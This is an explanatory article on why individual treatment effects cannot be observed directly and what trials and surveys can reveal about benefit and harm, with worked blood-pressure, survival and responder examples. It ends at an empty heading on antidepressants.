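# Individual treatment effects: why they are hard to know, and how AI advisers should say so

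## What an individual treatment effect is and why it is never observed directly

An individual treatment effect is the difference between what happens to one person under a treatment and what would have happened to the same person, over the same period, without it. The treatment can be anything with an effect to measure, such as a drug, a diet or a way of studying. Medicine, economics and education research all use the concept, but in every field nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person over the same period. Researchers can instead estimate the average effect over a group of people. Most advice to individuals rests on such averages, even when its wording suggests something more personal.

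Suppose a user tells an AI adviser (a system, usually a chatbot, that recommends what a particular person should do) that she is 58, walks to work, eats a lot of salty food, and has a systolic blood pressure (the upper number) of 156 mm Hg. The adviser replies that a certain drug "will work well for you". She takes it, and three months later her systolic pressure is 144.

Some of the fall of 12 might have happened without the drug, because blood pressure drifts and people tend to ask for advice when a reading is unusually high. If she would have come down to 150 anyway, the drug did only half of what she credits it with. So the fall alone doesn't confirm the adviser's sentence, which is true only if her reading with the drug is well below the reading she would have had without it. Knowing whether it is true requires both numbers.

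### Two potential outcomes, one of them missing

Statisticians call those two numbers her potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome with the treatment, and Y(0) is the outcome without it. The individual effect is Y(1) − Y(0). If the user would have reached 150 without the treatment, her individual effect is 144 − 150, or −6.

*Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) traces the notation to Jerzy Neyman, who introduced it for randomized experiments in 1923, and to Donald Rubin, who extended it to studies without randomization in 1974. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) gave the name "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" to the fact that no one can observe both outcomes on the same unit, or therefore the effect.

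Holland's examples show that people constantly get around this problem by making assumptions. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on is sure that the switch did it, because she assumes the room would otherwise have stayed dark. She would be much less sure if the light had been flickering on and off by itself all evening. A fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic program is a harder case, since no one can give the child the same year again with the standard program. Treatment for blood pressure falls between these cases. One can stop the drug and measure again, as trials in a single person do, but this assumes that the response stays stable over time and that the first round of treatment has no lasting effect.

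An effect is always relative to an alternative, as Holland stresses, and the adviser who says "will work well for you" hasn't said whether the alternative is no drug, a different drug or less salt. Wang and colleagues add that the treatment has to be one well-defined thing, and that one person's treatment must not change another person's result. Drugs usually meet both conditions, but diets often don't. "Eat less salt" covers dozens of ways of eating, each with its own Y(1), and a user who cooks for a household also changes what the others eat.

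The effect of a treatment on the same unit can also vary from one occasion to the next, partly by chance, as Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*. They simulated trials of a hypothetical school program, using data on New York City high schools, with the share of students who take college entrance exams as the outcome. For 24 of the 100 schools in a simulated sample, the program's effect on that one occasion had the opposite sign to the school's own average effect over many occasions. So "the effect on you" could mean the effect this spring or the effect in general, and whether the treatment is worthwhile can depend on which is meant.

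### Why randomization still recovers the average

The average effect is the mean of the individual effects over a population, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for "the mean of". At first sight this is no better, since it averages quantities that nobody can see. But the mean of a set of differences equals the difference of the means:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Computing the left side requires both outcomes from every person, while the right side requires only the mean outcome with the treatment and the mean outcome without it, which can come from different people.

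Comparing patients who received different treatments can mislead if the groups differed to begin with. *Flexible Imputation of Missing Data*, a textbook by the statistician Stef van Buuren, has a section called *Need for individual causal effects* with an invented table of eight stroke patients, showing how many years each would live after a new surgery and after the standard one. The new surgery shortens these patients' lives by two years on average, although three of them gain a year or two. Suppose a perfect doctor gives the new surgery to only those three. They live 11 years on average and the other five live 5.4, so the new surgery appears to add 5.6 years, but a hospital that therefore gave it to everyone would shorten lives on average. The three were hardier to begin with and would have lived almost ten years on average even after the standard surgery.

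Assigning the treatment by coin flip removes this problem, because both groups then have roughly the same proportions of hardy and frail people. The mean of the treated group estimates E[Y(1)] for the whole population, the mean of the untreated group estimates E[Y(0)], and the difference between the two means estimates the average effect. Larger trials give more precise estimates. The method works even if the treatment affects people differently, which makes it robust but also means that the result can reveal very little about any one participant.

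The same average effect can come from different individual effects. Suppose a drug lowers systolic blood pressure by an average of 6 mm Hg in two populations. In population A, everyone's pressure falls by 6 mm Hg. In population B, it falls by 12 mm Hg in half the people and does not change in the other half.

| | Without the drug, Y(0) | With the drug, Y(1) | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
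| Population A, first half | 150 | 144 | −6 |
| Population A, second half | 156 | 150 | −6 |
| **Population A, mean** | **153** | **147** | **−6** |
| Population B, first half | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Population B, second half | 156 | 144 | −12 |
| **Population B, mean** | **153** | **147** | **−6** |

Suppose researchers run a large trial in each population, giving each participant either the drug or no drug. In both populations, the untreated participants have readings of 150 and 156 in equal numbers, and the treated participants have readings of 144 and 150 in equal numbers. The means are 153 without the drug and 147 with it, so both trials find an average fall of 6. Recruiting more people would not help tell the populations apart, because all the readings match, not just the averages.

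The populations differ only in which Y(0) goes with which Y(1) inside the same person. Randomization reveals how each potential outcome is distributed but not how the two are paired, as Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Potential Outcomes Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, explain. (These numbers are rigged to make the match exact. With others the spread of readings may give a hint, and group data do set some limits on the share of people who benefit.)

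The user's reading of 144 is possible in either population. The drug lowered it by 6 in population A and by 12 in population B. For a neighbor who takes the same drug and measures 150, the drug lowered the reading by 6 in A and had no effect in B. The same advice, based on the same trial evidence, would therefore be right for the neighbor in only one of the two populations.

Holland's solution is to assume a constant effect. If the treatment does the same thing to everyone, the average effect is also each person's individual effect. But he warns that if effects vary widely, then for a particular person the average "may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it". *Problem of causal inference*, the next section of van Buuren's book, quotes Neyman, who in 1935 dismissed effects on single plots of crops as "uninteresting and academic" so long as the average yields were identical.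 That view is reasonable for a farmer who owns all the plots, but the user is concerned only with her own blood pressure.

### Adding characteristics narrows the group

The natural remedy is to use what the user said about herself. The conditional average effect is the mean effect among people who share a list of characteristics L, such as age, sex and current blood pressure. It is written E[Y(1) − Y(0) | L], where the bar means "given". *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as the effect to expect for a random individual with those characteristics. An adviser who uses this number for the user therefore treats her as a random draw from the people who share her listed characteristics.

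Suppose half the people in population B test positive on a blood test, and the drug works (a fall of 12) in 80% of those who test positive and 20% of those who test negative. The conditional average effects are then falls of 9.6 and 2.4. Advice that uses the test will be wrong less often than advice based on the overall average of 6. But nobody in population B has an effect of 9.6, and the drug does nothing for one in five of those who test positive. A perfect test would produce averages of 12 and 0, which would be the individual effects. The averages alone would not prove this, because a group that averages 12 could be a mixture of people with effects of 6 and 18. In this simple example the readings would prove it, because everyone who tested positive would measure 156 without the drug and 144 with it.

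A treatment that helps on average can do nothing for some people and harm others. Wu and Wang imagine ten people with identical recorded characteristics and a conditional average effect of +0.1, where higher is better. Five of them gain 1 and five lose 0.8. The usual rule is to treat whenever the conditional average is positive, which would harm half of them.

The problem remains even when estimation is accurate. Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between “Conditional Average Treatment Effects” and “Individual Treatment Effects”*, simulated data in which each person's effect was 1 + x + z, with x measured and z not. In one version, z tended to fall as x rose, so the average effect was close to 1 at every level of x. A simple regression estimated those averages very accurately, but the individual effects ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. If x and z cancel exactly on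 average, so that the average effect is 1 at every level of x, Vegetabile's formula implies that a little over a third of people still have a negative effect.

Something similar happened in the school simulations by Bynum and colleagues. They computed a conditional average effect for each school from its size, advanced courses and ratio of counselors to students, but left out neighborhood poverty. Because of that omission, the conditional average had the opposite sign to the school's own average effect for 16 of the 100 schools. In most of those cases, it was negative even though the program helped the school.

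No matter how many characteristics we add, some that matter will always be unmeasured, and the groups shrink quickly with each addition. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 groups, so a trial of 2,000 people has about two people per group on average, or one per treatment if random assignment happens to split them evenly.

### Which group a person belongs to

The user is a 58-year-old woman who walks regularly and eats a lot of salt, and each of these traits puts her in a different group. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, a scoping review, notes this limit of reporting trial results one subgroup at a time, since a person belongs to many subgroups at once and these may benefit to different degrees. This is an example of the reference class problem. In the National Academies' *Caring for the Individual Patient* (2019), the clinical researcher David Kent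 describes evidence-based medicine as drawing inferences about a single person from a group that the person resembles, which leaves open how to define resemblance.

Vegetabile has an example in which the choice of group decides everything. Each person has three independent characteristics, on scales where 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation. Call them x₁, x₂ and z; a randomized trial records only the first two. The individual effect is x₁² − x₂² + z² + 1. Take a person who scores 2 on both recorded characteristics:

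- Among people who share her x₁, the average effect is x₁² + 1, or 5.
- Among people who share her x₂, it is 3 − x₂², or −1.
- Among people who share both, it is 2.
- Her own effect is 1 + z², which no one can compute without z.

All three averages are correct, and a single trial can estimate all of them. An adviser who knew only x₁ would strongly recommend the treatment to her, while one who knew only x₂ would advise against it. Asking the user one more question could reverse the advice, even if the adviser learned nothing new about the treatment. Using every recorded characteristic is a sensible default, but the trial's designers chose which ones to record.

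### Predicting the outcome and predicting the effect

A characteristic can be very informative about a person and still be useless for choosing a treatment. Lipkovich, Svensson and colleagues (2023), in *Modern approaches for evaluating treatment effect heterogeneity*, separate prognostic factors, which predict how a person will fare without the treatment, from predictive factors, which predict how much difference the treatment will make. They argue that predictive factors should guide treatment decisions, and complain that the literature on precision medicine often fails to distinguish the two.

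Suppose that in Population A, the people who would measure 156 without the drug eat a lot of salt and those who would measure 150 do not. Salt intake is then a purely prognostic factor. It predicts blood pressure perfectly but doesn't help in deciding who should take the drug, because the drug lowers everyone's pressure by 6. As an example of a factor that does predict an effect, van Buuren cites a 2002 study in which estrogen replacement therapy raised HDL cholesterol (the "good" kind) twice as much in women with one variant of an estrogen receptor gene as in other women.

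When the outcome is a risk, anything that predicts the risk can also help predict the absolute benefit of treatment. If a drug cuts everyone's risk of a stroke by a quarter, it lowers a 40% risk by ten percentage points and a 4% risk by one. *Estimating individualized treatment effects from randomized controlled trials* describes how some models rely on this mathematical dependency between baseline risk and treatment effect. In the stroke example, though, predicting benefit from risk is only as reliable as the assumption that the drug cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion.

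The age, blood pressure and habits that the user typed in are good predictors of what will happen to her. They may not predict what the drug will do for her, and only data that compare treated with untreated people can show whether they do. An adviser could be excellent at predicting what will happen to her and know almost nothing about the drug's effect on her, and she would have trouble telling. She can check a forecast of her blood pressure by waiting three months, but she has no such way to check a forecast of her individual effect. Lipkovich and colleagues note that model builders lack the true individual effects even for the people whose data they used to build the model.

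## What theory says group data can reveal about benefit and harm

Group data never show which two outcomes belong to the same person, but they rule out some possibilities. How much they rule out is easiest to work out when the outcome is yes or no, such as whether someone survives a disease or dies of it.

### The limits from a perfect trial

In a hypothetical trial of a drug for a deadly disease, a share p of the treated patients survive, and a share q of the untreated ones. The trial is so large and well run that neither chance nor bias affects the results. If each patient's two potential outcomes, with the drug and without it, are fixed, there are only four kinds of patient. The drug benefits those who would survive only with it and harms those who would survive only without it. It makes no difference to those who would survive either way or die either way.

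The patients who survive with the drug are those who benefit plus those who survive either way. The patients who survive without it are those it harms plus, again, those who survive either way. Subtracting one from the other removes the group they have in common:

p − q = share who benefit − share harmed

Anyone who knew one of these shares could therefore calculate the other. The trial reveals neither, but it does confine them. The share harmed can't be less than zero, so the share who benefit is at least p − q. And everyone who benefits would survive with the drug (a share p) and die without it (a share 1 − q), so the share who benefit can't exceed either of those. Together:

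max(0, p − q) ≤ share who benefit ≤ min(p, 1 − q)

In *Personalized decision making*, the computer scientists Mueller and Pearl (2023) use an invented drug with p = 0.49 and q = 0.21. In the table below, h is the number of patients in every 100 whom the drug would kill.

| Per 100 patients | Would survive without the drug | Would die without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would survive with the drug | 21 − h | 28 + h | 49 |
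| Would die with it | h | 51 − h | 51 |
| **Total** | **21** | **79** | **100** |

The trial fixes only the totals. Any value of h from 0 to 21 fits them, and a higher value would make the top left cell negative. So the drug saves between 28% and 49% of patients and kills between 0% and 21%.

The same uncertainty applies to a patient who took the drug and survived. Of every 49 treated survivors, between 28 and 49 survived because of the drug, so the chance that it saved her is between 57% and 100%. This uncertainty also affects the "number needed to treat", a popular measure of how many patients must take a treatment for one of them to benefit. Researchers usually calculate it as 1/(p − q), which here is about 3.6. Mueller and Pearl object in the 2022 preprint of the same paper that this is correct only if the drug harms nobody. Otherwise the trial shows only that the number is between about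 2 and 3.6.

The gap between the upper and lower limits equals the smallest of p, 1 − p, q and 1 − q, which here is 21 percentage points. It is zero only when everyone or no one survives in one arm of the trial. If nobody survives untreated, the drug can't kill anyone who would otherwise have lived, and it saved every treated survivor. The statisticians Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, regard such cases as very unusual. Assuming that the drug harms nobody also gives an exact figure for the share who benefit, p − q, but the results of most trials can't confirm that assumption.

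Measured characteristics narrow the limits if they make outcomes more predictable. Suppose a blood test splits the patients into equal halves. In one half, 90% survive with the drug and 42% without it; in the other, 8% survive with it and 0% without it. The overall averages are still 49% and 21%, but now the drug can kill at most 10% of the first half and nobody in the second. That is at most 5% of all patients, whereas the overall averages alone allow up to 21%. The size of the trial limits how finely the patients can be split.

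### Adding what people choose for themselves

Mueller and Pearl narrow the limits in another way, by combining the trial with a survey of people who decided for themselves whether to take the drug. The differences between people who take a drug and people who avoid it usually make such data misleading, but they are useful here because people's choices can depend on things about them that nobody has measured.

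Their simplest example is a drug trial in which 10% of patients die in each arm. The drug might have no effect on anyone, or it might save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. Suppose a survey then finds that everyone who chose for themselves survived, whether or not they took the drug. The drug must affect some people, because otherwise about 10% of this group would have died whatever they chose. If the survey instead finds that everyone who chose the drug died and everyone who avoided it survived, the drug can't save anyone, because the takers died despite taking it and the avoiders survived without it.

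In the main example, men and women have almost the same trial results. With the drug, 49% of men and 48.9% of women survive, and 21% of each sex survive without it. In a survey after the drug is approved, 70% of each sex take it. The survival rate among men is 70% whether or not they take the drug, but among women it is 27% for those who take it and 70% for those who don't.

Take 1,000 men. According to the survey, 700 take the drug and 490 of those survive. According to the trial, 490 would survive if all 1,000 took it. The takers already account for all 490, so none of the 300 avoiders would survive on the drug. In the same way, 210 of the avoiders survive without the drug, and the trial implies that only 210 of the 1,000 would survive if nobody took it, so none of the takers would survive without it. Doing the same for women gives:

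| | Survive with the drug | Survive without it | Saved by it | Killed by it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 men who take it | 490 | 0 | 490 | 0 |
| 300 men who avoid it | 0 | 210 | 0 | 210 |
| 700 women who take it | 189 | 0 | 189 | 0 |
| 300 women who avoid it | 300 | 210 | 90 | 0 |

The drug therefore saves 49% of men and kills 21%, while it saves 27.9% of women and kills none, a difference that did not show up in the trial alone.

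Most data would not work out so neatly. The general limits, which Mueller and Pearl take from work by Jin Tian and Pearl in 2000, use two numbers from the survey. Let s be the share of all the people surveyed who survived, and m the share who either took the drug and survived or avoided it and died. Then:

max(0, p − q, s − q, p − s) ≤ share who benefit ≤ min(p, 1 − q, m, 1 − m + p − q)

For men, s − q gives the lower bound. When they choose for themselves, 70% of men survive, and when none get the drug, 21% do. Only men whom the drug saves can account for the difference, so the drug saves at least 49% of men. For women, m gives the upper bound. A woman whom the drug saves would survive with it and die without it, so in the survey she must be either a taker who survived (18.9% of women) or an avoider who died (9%). The drug can therefore save at most 27.9% of women.

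Comparing survival when people choose whether to take a drug with survival when everyone takes it can also show that the drug harms some people. Among the men, 70% survive when they choose for themselves but only 49% survive when they all take the drug, so taking the drug must kill some men who would otherwise avoid it and survive.

Mueller and Pearl suggest looking for a marker, perhaps a gene, that identifies the men whom the drug would kill. If doctors withheld it from only those men, 70% of all men would survive. But in this example, 70% of men already survive when they choose for themselves whether to take the drug.

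### What the example assumes

The subtraction works only if the trial and the survey describe the same population. The drug must also have the same effect on a man whether he chose it or researchers assigned it to him, an assumption called consistency. Mueller and Pearl further assume that everyone in the trial takes what they are given, there are no selection biases or placebo effects, and the survey is accurate. A footnote in the preprint acknowledges that clinical experts rarely rely on consistency across settings, because joining a trial creates fears and expectations that can change how patients respond. Trials also recruit by strict health criteria, so their participants often differ from the people who later use the drug.

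Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, state the assumptions formally and add that nothing relevant must change between collecting the data and making the decision. This requirement could easily fail here, because if men read about these results and began to choose differently, their choices would no longer carry the same information.

The example also depends on exact figures. In the survey, men who took the drug and survived make up 49% of all men, so if the assumptions hold, trial survival with the drug can't be lower than 49%, which is exactly what it is. The 21% survival without the drug is also the lowest possible. With 1,000 men in each arm, chance alone could easily move either figure by a point or two, and a trial result of 48% with the drug would be inconsistent with the survey. Mueller and Pearl picked figures that make the upper and lower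 limits meet, and they acknowledge that limits are often the best one can get.

### Whether the split should affect the decision

In their reply to Mueller and Pearl (revised March 2025), Dawid and Senn call the approach "dangerously misguided". They argue that deciding whether to treat a patient requires predicting only how someone with her characteristics is likely to fare with the treatment and without it. A randomized trial can supply both predictions. Treating whenever the average effect for patients with the same characteristics is positive maximizes the number of recoveries.

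Of 1,000 men, 490 survive if all take the drug and 210 survive if none do. Withholding it from men because it kills 21% of them would cause 280 more deaths than giving it to all of them.

Mueller and Pearl think the split between people saved and people killed matters to patients. They imagine that the drug with 10% deaths in each arm also relieves pain. They expect everybody to want it if it has no effect on anyone's survival, but they expect people in mild pain to refuse it if it saves 10% and kills 10%. Yet in both cases a patient's chance of dying is 10% whether or not she takes the drug, so refusing makes sense only if she minds being killed by a drug more than dying of the disease. They also mention a patient who thinks the drug is safe for her because a relative took it and recovered. If the relative's recovery is informative, it is just another characteristic of the patient, and the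 average effect among people with such a relative already reflects it.

So the dispute is largely about whether a death the drug causes should count for more than a death it prevents. If it counts w times as much, the net gain from treating 100 patients is the number saved minus w times the number killed (h), which for this drug is 28 − (w − 1)h. When w is 1, h drops out and only the average effect matters. When w is greater than 1, h matters too, but it doesn't always change the decision. Even if h is at its maximum of 21, the net gain is positive as long as w is below 2⅓. Someone who counted each death caused as two deaths prevented would therefore give men the drug without needing the survey.

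Sarvet and Stensrud distinguish counterfactual harm from interventionist harm. Counterfactual harm occurs when a patient takes a treatment and fares worse than she would have without it. Interventionist harm occurs when a patient takes a treatment that makes people with her relevant characteristics fare worse on average. They note that a doctor who gives one of two equally good standard treatments is following accepted medical ethics, even though some patients would have done better on the other. They also warn that, in general, "more people will die" if policymakers give extra weight to counterfactual harm.

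Nobody can check afterwards whether a policy achieved its aim, because almost no patient ever learns which of the four kinds she was. And when the upper and lower limits differ, the decision-maker also needs a rule for dealing with the remaining uncertainty, such as minimizing the worst possible regret or maximizing the worst possible result. Different rules can lead to different treatments, even with unlimited data.

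### Whether finding harm requires counterfactuals

Mueller and Pearl answered Sarvet and Stensrud in a commentary for the *American Journal of Epidemiology*. They called a counterfactual approach "vital for effective decision-making policies" and again used the example of the men. They argued that someone who looks only at averages sees a gain of 28 percentage points and no harm, while the counterfactual analysis shows that the drug kills 21% of them.

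Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that this comparison is unfair because only the counterfactual analysis used the survey. They redo the analysis of averages with the survey included, treating each man's intention to take or avoid the drug as one of his characteristics. The drug lowers the death rate by 70 percentage points among men who intend to take it and raises the rate by the same amount among men who intend to avoid it. These are ordinary conditional average effects, and they show both that the drug endangers some men and which men those are. The resulting advice is to let the men in both groups do what they already intended.

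Sarvet and Stensrud also prove a general result. A trial and a survey together prove that a treatment harms somebody in the counterfactual sense if and only if they prove that it does more harm than good, on average, either to the people who intend to take it or to those who intend to avoid it. They add that exact figures like Mueller and Pearl's 21% implicitly depend on some outcomes being certain. In the example, every man who takes the drug would certainly have died without it, and every man who avoids it would certainly have died with it, but real patients are unlikely to choose so accurately.

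This seems a convincing answer to the claim that finding harm requires counterfactuals. It doesn't settle whether people should give extra weight to harm. A drug can harm people even when we can't prove it from the data, and anyone with a w above 1 may still want to know how many people it harms.

### If outcomes are partly chance

The discussion so far has assumed that each patient's two outcomes are fixed facts. Dawid doubts that such facts exist. In his lecture slides *Causal Inference Isn't What You Think It Is* (2020), he points out that a response may develop partly by chance after the treatment. If so, at the time of the decision there would be only a probability that this patient will survive on the drug, and no fact about whether they will.

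On this view, the trial result could mean that every patient has a 49% chance of surviving with the drug and a 21% chance without it. The drug would then benefit everyone equally, by 28 percentage points, with no separate group of patients whom it kills. Senn (2016), in *Painful dichotomies*, describes benefit as an increase in probability that every patient may share.

The two views can lead experts to misunderstand each other. In *a counterexample to the potential outcomes model for causal inference* (2021), the statistician Andrew Gelman recounts telling a colleague, Vickers, that a treatment can't have the same effect on everyone if the outcome is yes or no. Vickers disagreed. Gelman is right if outcomes are fixed, because each person's effect must then be −1, 0 or 1, so it can't be, say, 0.28 for everyone. Everyone can have an effect of 0.28 if the effect is a change in the probability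 of the outcome.

Even then, what counts as "the same effect" depends on the scale. Battey and Edgar argue in *Treatment Effect* that a treatment acts on the probability distribution of the outcome rather than on the outcome itself, and they prefer a scale on which the effect is stable from person to person. For yes-or-no outcomes, this could be the logarithm of the odds. A drug that raises a 21% chance of survival to 49% multiplies the odds by about 3.6. If it multiplies the odds by the same amount for a patient whose chance was 5%, her chance rises to only 16%.

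Whether outcomes are fixed or a matter of chance makes no difference to someone who wants as many people as possible to survive. It can make a difference to someone who gives extra weight to harm. *Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2025) gives an example in which a player must choose between an old gun that kills with probability 1/6 and a new one that kills with probability 1/7. The new gun is obviously better. But if both outcomes are fixed and independent of each other, the player would survive only with the new gun in 6 of 42 equally likely cases, and only with the old gun in 5. A rule that counts each death caused by switching twice as heavily as each life saved gives the new gun a score of 6 − 10 = −4, so it recommends the old gun.

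Gelman and Mikhaeil then change the story but keep the numbers. A snakebite is fatal without an antidote. The current antidote fails in the one-sixth of people who have a certain genetic condition, and a new one fails in the one-seventh who have a different condition. Switching would kill particular people whom the old antidote would have saved, so it is at least understandable to be reluctant to switch. For the roulette, they propose comparing each player's probabilities of survival instead of fixed outcomes. By that comparison, the new gun improves everyone's chances and harms no one.

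Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend giving extra weight to harm against the charge of incoherence. They prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, whether outcomes are fixed or depend on chance, provided that a person ranks complete sets of potential outcomes and not just the outcomes that occur. They also apply the roulette numbers to bail decisions. With cash bail, 6/7 of arrested people avoid being arrested again before trial, and with simple release 5/6 do. If the two outcomes are again independent, bail prevents a new arrest for about 14% of people and causes one for about 12%. A judge could reasonably give more weight to the harm the court causes. Koch and colleagues also object to Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy of averaging over chance first, because a rule that ignores counterfactuals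 can usually reproduce it, so the extra weight for harm disappears. But they accept that group data generally can't determine the expected value of a choice for someone who gives harm extra weight.

In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) agrees with Dawid that we shouldn't assume a fixed outcome behind every probability, but he thinks counterfactual questions still have probabilistic answers. If a model includes every real cause and some chance remains, he argues, the two potential outcomes must be independent. Suppose a patient's chance of survival, given every relevant cause, is 49% with the drug and 21% without it. The probability that the drug would save her is then 0.49 × 0.79, or about 39%, and the probability that it would kill her is 0.21 × 0.51, or about 11%. This method gives exact numbers where the trial gave only limits, but it requires knowing every cause of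 a patient's survival, and nobody can list them all. Beckers expects it to be most useful for systems built by people, such as computer programs.

Both sides accept that the individual effect is not identified, meaning that even perfect data of these kinds would not determine it. Dawid and Senn's approach avoids it for that reason, and Mueller and Pearl say that a patient who knows that a drug saves 10% and kills 10% can't tell whether it will save or kill her. Even for the men in their main example, whose limits meet, the data give only the shares who benefit or are harmed. A man who intends to take the drug knows that it saves 70% of men like him and that the other 30% die regardless. If he takes it and survives, he can conclude that it saved him, because no man like him survives without it. Most patients who recover can't conclude that treatment saved them, because they had some chance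 of recovering without it.

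## What two-group trials reveal about differences between people

Trial reports often count "responders", meaning patients who pass some mark, such as a 50% fall in symptoms, by the end of treatment. These counts don't show how many people the treatment works for, even though the word "responder" suggests that the treatment caused the improvement. As Senn (2019) points out in *A statistical sceptic's view of personalised medicine*, the word only means that someone "was observed to improve", and some of these patients would have improved anyway.

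### Counting responders

Senn's main example is a review in which Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence, combined 23 headache studies. Two hours after taking paracetamol, 59% of patients had at most a mild headache, compared with 49% after a placebo. The difference is ten percentage points, so the number needed to treat is 10, but this does not show that paracetamol helps one person in ten.

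To test that conclusion, Senn simulated 6,000 headaches that would last 2.97 hours on average with a placebo, and assumed that paracetamol would shorten each by about a quarter. He then randomly deleted one of the two durations for each headache, since a real trial would observe only one. Of the simulated headaches, 49% ended within two hours on placebo and 59% on paracetamol, which matches the Cochrane result. A number needed to treat of 10 is therefore compatible with a drug that shortens every headache by the same proportion.

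The cut-off at two hours creates the apparent responders:

| Duration with placebo | Duration with paracetamol | Time saved | Over within two hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 45 minutes | 15 minutes | Yes, with either |
| 2 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes | 35 minutes | Only with paracetamol |
| 4 hours | 3 hours | 1 hour | No, with either |

Only headaches that would otherwise last between 2 hours and about 2 hours 40 minutes change category, and these are a tenth of the total. The person with the four-hour headache benefits the most but counts as a non-responder.

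The same thing can happen with depression, where trials often define response as a 50% fall in symptom scores. Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan (2020), in *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults*, simulated a trial in which the average score starts at 25 and ends at 12.5 with an antidepressant and 14.5 with a placebo. Suppose everyone starts at exactly 25, final scores follow a bell curve with the simulation's standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 8, and the drug lowers every final score by exactly 2 points. Then 50% of patients on the drug and 40% of those on the placebo count as responders. The number needed to treat is again 10, although the drug has the same effect on everyone.

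In a 2015 comment in *Nature*, Nicholas Schork wrote that America's ten best-selling drugs each help only a minority of their users, between 1 in 25 and 1 in 4. The lowest figure was for esomeprazole (Nexium), a heartburn drug. In *Personal perils*, Senn looks at one of the trials behind that figure, which compared esomeprazole with pantoprazole, a drug of the same class. Within eight weeks, esomeprazole healed 92.1% of patients with an inflamed esophagus and pantoprazole healed 87.3%. The difference of 4.8 points gives a number needed to treat of 21, and pooling several such trials gave 25. So "1 in 25" reflects the small advantage of one very effective drug over another. It doesn't give the share of patients who would heal on esomeprazole but not on pantoprazole, which could be anywhere between 4.8% and 12.7% in this trial, according to the limits for yes-or-no outcomes. The number needed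 to treat also depends on when healing is measured. At four weeks the difference was 8.7 points, which gives a number needed to treat of about 12.

Official publications have made similar claims. According to a chart in a 2013 report by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), drugs are ineffective in 40% of asthma patients. Senn's *Responder despondency* traces the FDA's figures to a 2001 paper, which derived them from a drug reference book without explaining how.

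Another problem with cut-offs is that the same patient can pass on one day and fail on the next, as asthma trials show. The FDA has sometimes defined response as a 15% increase in the amount of air a patient can blow out in one second. For one drug that Senn worked on, the average increase after 12 hours was about 18%. If that were every patient's true average, many would still fall below 15% on a single measurement, and researchers could raise the number of responders just by averaging several measurements. In another trial, 71 patients took two doses of the asthma drug formoterol at different times. Eight of them passed the mark on 12 micrograms but not on 24. It is hard to believe that a dose works for someone and twice the dose doesn't, so Senn attributes this to variation within patients.

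### Comparing the spread of outcomes

Two-group trials give an indirect clue about whether a treatment's effects differ between people. A treatment that changes everyone's outcome by the same amount shifts the group's average but not its spread. Cortés, González and colleagues (2019), in *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?*, give the example of a trial in 340 people with high blood pressure and sleep apnea, which compared a machine that keeps the airways open during sleep with a sham version. The machine lowered systolic pressure by an average of 2.1 mm Hg more than the sham did, and the final readings had a standard deviation of 13 in both groups. A constant effect of 2.1 would produce this result. If the machine had lowered some people's pressure a lot and others' not at all, regardless of what their pressure would otherwise have been, the treated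 group's readings would have been more spread out.

A difference in the spread of outcomes between the treated and placebo groups is a clue that a treatment affects people differently. The treated group's spread alone can mislead. Howes and Chapman (2024), in *Understanding variability*, imagine two antidepressants that each beat placebo by 2 points on average. Outcomes have a standard deviation of 4 in the trial of drug A and 10 in the trial of drug B. They calculate that about 7% of patients on drug A and 27% on drug B improve by at least 8 points more than on placebo. But this treats the spread of outcomes as the spread of effects. If drug B's placebo group also has a standard deviation of 10, the drug may have improved everyone by exactly 2 points.

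Volkmann (2020), in *On the Relationship between Treatment Effect Heterogeneity and the Variability Ratio*, worked out how the two are connected. A patient's improvement with the treatment equals her improvement with a placebo plus her individual effect. By the usual rule for the variance (the squared standard deviation) of a sum:

SD_t² = SD_p² + SD_te² + 2ρ·SD_p·SD_te

Here SD_t and SD_p are the standard deviations of improvement in the treated and placebo groups, and SD_te is the standard deviation of the individual effects. The correlation ρ (rho) shows whether patients who would improve more on placebo tend to have larger effects (ρ above 0) or smaller ones (ρ below 0). Writing v for the ratio SD_t/SD_p and rearranging gives:

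v² − 1 = (SD_te + ρ·SD_p)²/SD_p² − ρ²

A trial provides estimates of v and SD_p but not of ρ, which would require both outcomes from the same patients. Estimating SD_te therefore requires assuming a value for ρ.

In antidepressant trials SD_p is about 7.7 points on the Hamilton scale, a common measure of depression that runs from 0 to 52. Suppose v is 1.02, meaning that outcomes are 2% more spread out with the drug. If ρ is 0, the formula gives SD_te = 7.7 × √(1.02² − 1), or about 1.5 points. If ρ is −0.4, it gives 7.7 × (√(1.02² − 1 + 0.4²) + 0.4), or about 6.5. The last two columns below assume an average effect of 2 points and a bell curve of individual effects:

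| Assumed ρ | Standard deviation of effects | Gain more than 7 points | Do worse than on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.1% | 10% |
| −0.2 | 3.7 | 9% | 29% |
| −0.4 | 6.5 | 22% | 38% |
| −1 | 15.5 | 37% | 45% |

Every row fits the same trial results, so equal spread doesn't prove equal effects. A treatment that helps most where patients would otherwise do worst can pull some outcomes together while pushing others apart. When v is 1, SD_te can be anything from zero to twice SD_p. The blood pressure example covers both extremes. The readings had a standard deviation of 3 with and without the drug in both populations, but the effects had a standard deviation of 0 in population A and 6 in population B.

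### Antidepressants

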